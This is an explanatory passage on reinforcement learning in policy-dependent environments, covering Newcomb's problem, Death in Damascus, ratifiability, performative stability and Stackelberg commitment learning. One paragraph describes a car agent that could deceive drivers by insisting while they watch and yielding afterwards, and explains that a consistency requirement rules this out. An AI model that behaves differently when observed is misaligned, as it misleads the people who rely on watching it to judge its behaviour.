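Whether Newcomb's problem is an ordinary MDP depends on how the prediction works. In most versions, the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy c, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary MDP, because the chance of a full box depends only on the action. One-boxing then earns 10c and two-boxing earns 15 − 10c, so a standard learner would learn to one-box if c were above 75%.

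### Why value-based learners two-box

Bell and colleagues call a policy-dependent environment a Newcomblike decision process. They study value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value.

A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner explores forever, and if its estimates become accurate and its policy converges, then the limit policy is ratifiable. Otherwise, the limit policy would sometimes choose an action that is worse, under that policy, than another one. But the learner's estimates would eventually rank the two correctly, and its probability of choosing the worse action would approach zero, so it couldn't converge to a policy that keeps choosing that action.

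Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. When a learner one-boxes 99% of the time, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 14.9, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. Once it two-boxes 99% of the time, one-boxing earns 0.1 on average and two-boxing earns 5.1. Two-boxing still earns more, so the learner keeps doing it, although its overall reward has fallen by about half.

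A learner that stops exploring may have wrong estimates for the actions it no longer takes. The policy it converges to only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy satisfies this condition, so a learner that never tries two-boxing can one-box forever. Too little exploration can therefore preserve the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, although it can leave the can-collecting robot stuck with a bad one.

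### When learning never settles

A Newcomblike process always has a ratifiable policy if its transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal and gives an average reward of 5.

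A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate 99% of the time can't converge to this policy, because it always strongly favours one city. The favoured city earns 0.1 on average and the other earns 9.9, so the learner eventually switches, and the payoffs then reverse. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, it earns only about 0.2 per round, because Death responds to its current policy rather than its long-run average.

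Softmax learners, which give better-rated actions higher probabilities and favor them more strongly over time, can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. The optimal policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax learner reliably found this policy as long as its preference for better-rated actions strengthened slowly enough.

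Slow learning doesn't always help. In the Repellor Problem, which has three actions, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often. Near this policy, an action's expected reward rises as the learner chooses it more often, so small imbalances grow. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that explores forever and uses the same learning rate for every action almost surely never converges on this problem. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a reward of −10 for a loss and 1 for a win, against an opponent that uses the learner's own probabilities. The learners kept cycling between the actions, though there is no proof that they would do so forever.

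### Ratifiable and performatively stable policies

Ratifiability, in Bell and colleagues' framework, is an equilibrium notion closely related to performative stability, because each policy π produces specific transition probabilities and expected rewards, which together define an environment M(π). Mandal and colleagues say that the framework does not lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment depends on the policy in a random way, but M(π) is still defined when the dependence is random.

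A stable policy π has to be at least as good in M(π) as every other complete policy, whereas ratifiability is defined by comparing π with changes to one action at a time, assuming that the agent follows π afterwards.

If π is ratifiable in every state, it is also stable. This follows from the standard result that if no single change of action improves an MDP policy in any state, no combination of changes does. Conversely, a stable policy must be ratifiable in every state it reaches, since otherwise a better action there would raise its value. But it can prescribe bad actions for states it never reaches. For example, the policy of a car that always takes the better of two roads can be stable even if the car would crash on the other road.

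A policy can be ratifiable in every state it reaches without being performatively stable. For a single policy, this weaker condition is the same as Mandal's local stability with a gap of zero. In the two-stage survival chain, the policy that always chooses action 2 meets the condition because both actions are worth nothing at the only stage it reaches, but it isn't performatively stable.

| Policy | Ratifiable where it goes | Ratifiable everywhere | Performatively stable |
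|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always one-box (optimal) | No | No | No |
| Take the better road, but crash on the other | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always choose action 2 in the survival chain | Yes | No | No |

If a value-based learner keeps trying every action in every state forever, and its estimates become accurate in the limit, any policy it converges to must therefore be performatively stable. In a policy-dependent environment, standard reinforcement learning has the same possible end points as retraining without a penalty, and may miss the performatively optimal policy for the same reason.

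For predictive models, the comparison depends on what people respond to. If the coin responds to each forecast as the forecaster issues it, the forecast is an action with an ordinary effect, and the only ratifiable forecast for X = +1 is the optimal one, 0.833. If the coin responds instead to the published value of θ, changing a single forecast doesn't change the outcome, and the only ratifiable forecast is the stable one, 0.75. Retraining reaches 0.75 in both cases.

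### Comparing whole policies

A learner can avoid two-boxing by assigning values to policies instead of actions. It then compares the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing with the 5 it would earn by always two-boxing. Chen and Huang's method of deploying slightly different policies would also work, since it would measure the upward slope of 5 + 5p.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares whole policies in this way. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions for agents that can't assign a probability to everything they are uncertain about. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case it considers possible.

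In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy c predicts one-boxing with probability (2c − 1)p + 1 − c. Increasing p from 0 to 1 changes the expected reward by 10(2c − 1) − 1, which is positive when c is above 0.55. The agent correctly one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. It also found the optimal policy in Death in Damascus.

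However, the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that calculated the expected reward of each policy would make the same choices. The result supports comparing policies instead of actions, but it isn't evidence that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to it. The implementation also covers only problems in which the state doesn't change.

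### A leader that commits first

Game theorists have long studied how to choose a policy when others will respond to it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and followers then choose their best responses. The leader's best commitment and the followers' best responses to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, give the example of two people who want to eat together. The leader values restaurant A at 2 and restaurant B at 1, the follower has the opposite preferences, and eating apart is worth nothing to either. If the leader plans to go to B, the follower will go there too. Going to B is performatively stable because the leader gains nothing by switching alone. But if the leader commits to A, the follower will go to A and the leader will get 2 instead of 1, so committing to A is performatively optimal.

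Perdomo and colleagues prove the same correspondence for strategic classification, where the bank's best commitment is the performatively optimal model. In their credit simulation, an applicant wants a lower predicted risk, but changing the features from x to x′ has a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). The applicant's best response is to shift each changeable feature by −ε times its weight in the model. The sensitivity ε is therefore high when the cost of changing features is low.

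Performative optimality doesn't require followers to respond rationally. Bell and colleagues doubt that most drivers reason rationally about rare but severe events such as crashes. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) define a behavioural Stackelberg equilibrium, in which followers may respond by any specified procedure. Under this broader definition, the leader's best commitment is a performatively optimal policy.

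Gerstgrasser and colleagues also make the larger-state argument precise. Each episode in their construction begins with a response phase, in which the followers present the leader's policy with situations and observe its actions. What the followers learn becomes a hidden part of the state. The leader then plays against their resulting strategies in a reward phase. The whole episode is a POMDP. The best policy in this POMDP is also the leader's best commitment if followers learn about the policy only from the actions they observe and the leader must behave the same way in both phases.

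If drivers watch a car once before deciding how to treat it, an unrestricted agent could deceive them, as described earlier, by insisting while they watch and yielding afterwards, which would earn it 15. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevent this by requiring consistent behaviour, so the policy can depend only on the current situation and not on earlier questions. The environment is then an ordinary POMDP, but the agent has to solve it under a restriction that POMDPs don't normally impose.

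The learner also has to receive credit for what it does in the response phase. Suppose the car insists with probability p in both phases. If we count only the effect of its actions in the reward phase, the slope of its expected reward with respect to p is −5, because yielding always earns 5 more than insisting. But insisting in the response phase makes drivers more careful, which adds 10 to the slope, so the true slope is +5. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an update based only on the reward phase can point in the wrong direction on average, as it does here.

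The theorem does not cover followers who read the policy's parameters instead of observing its actions. This may not matter much for simple rules. Applicants could work out a linear rule with ten features from the scores of 11 suitably chosen applications, but a large neural network would be much harder to reconstruct this way.

A leader can fail to learn if followers respond perfectly at once and it never sees them working out their response. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader can keep a follower cooperating by committing to punish defection. But if the follower always cooperates, the leader never has to carry out the threat and gets no feedback on it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes use this idea to construct a game in which neither Q-learning nor policy gradient methods can learn the best commitment.

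With a response phase, these methods work well in simulation. On 12 repeated games with five states each, Gerstgrasser and Parkes' method needed about 50,000 steps, while the reported results for an earlier method came after 1.28 billion. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' simulated marketplace, a platform learned which sellers to display while the sellers' pricing algorithms adapted. The platform's rules raised consumer surplus by 8.4% compared with the best fixed price cap. But the simulations restart the followers' learning in every episode, which a company can't do with what a city's drivers have learned about its cars.
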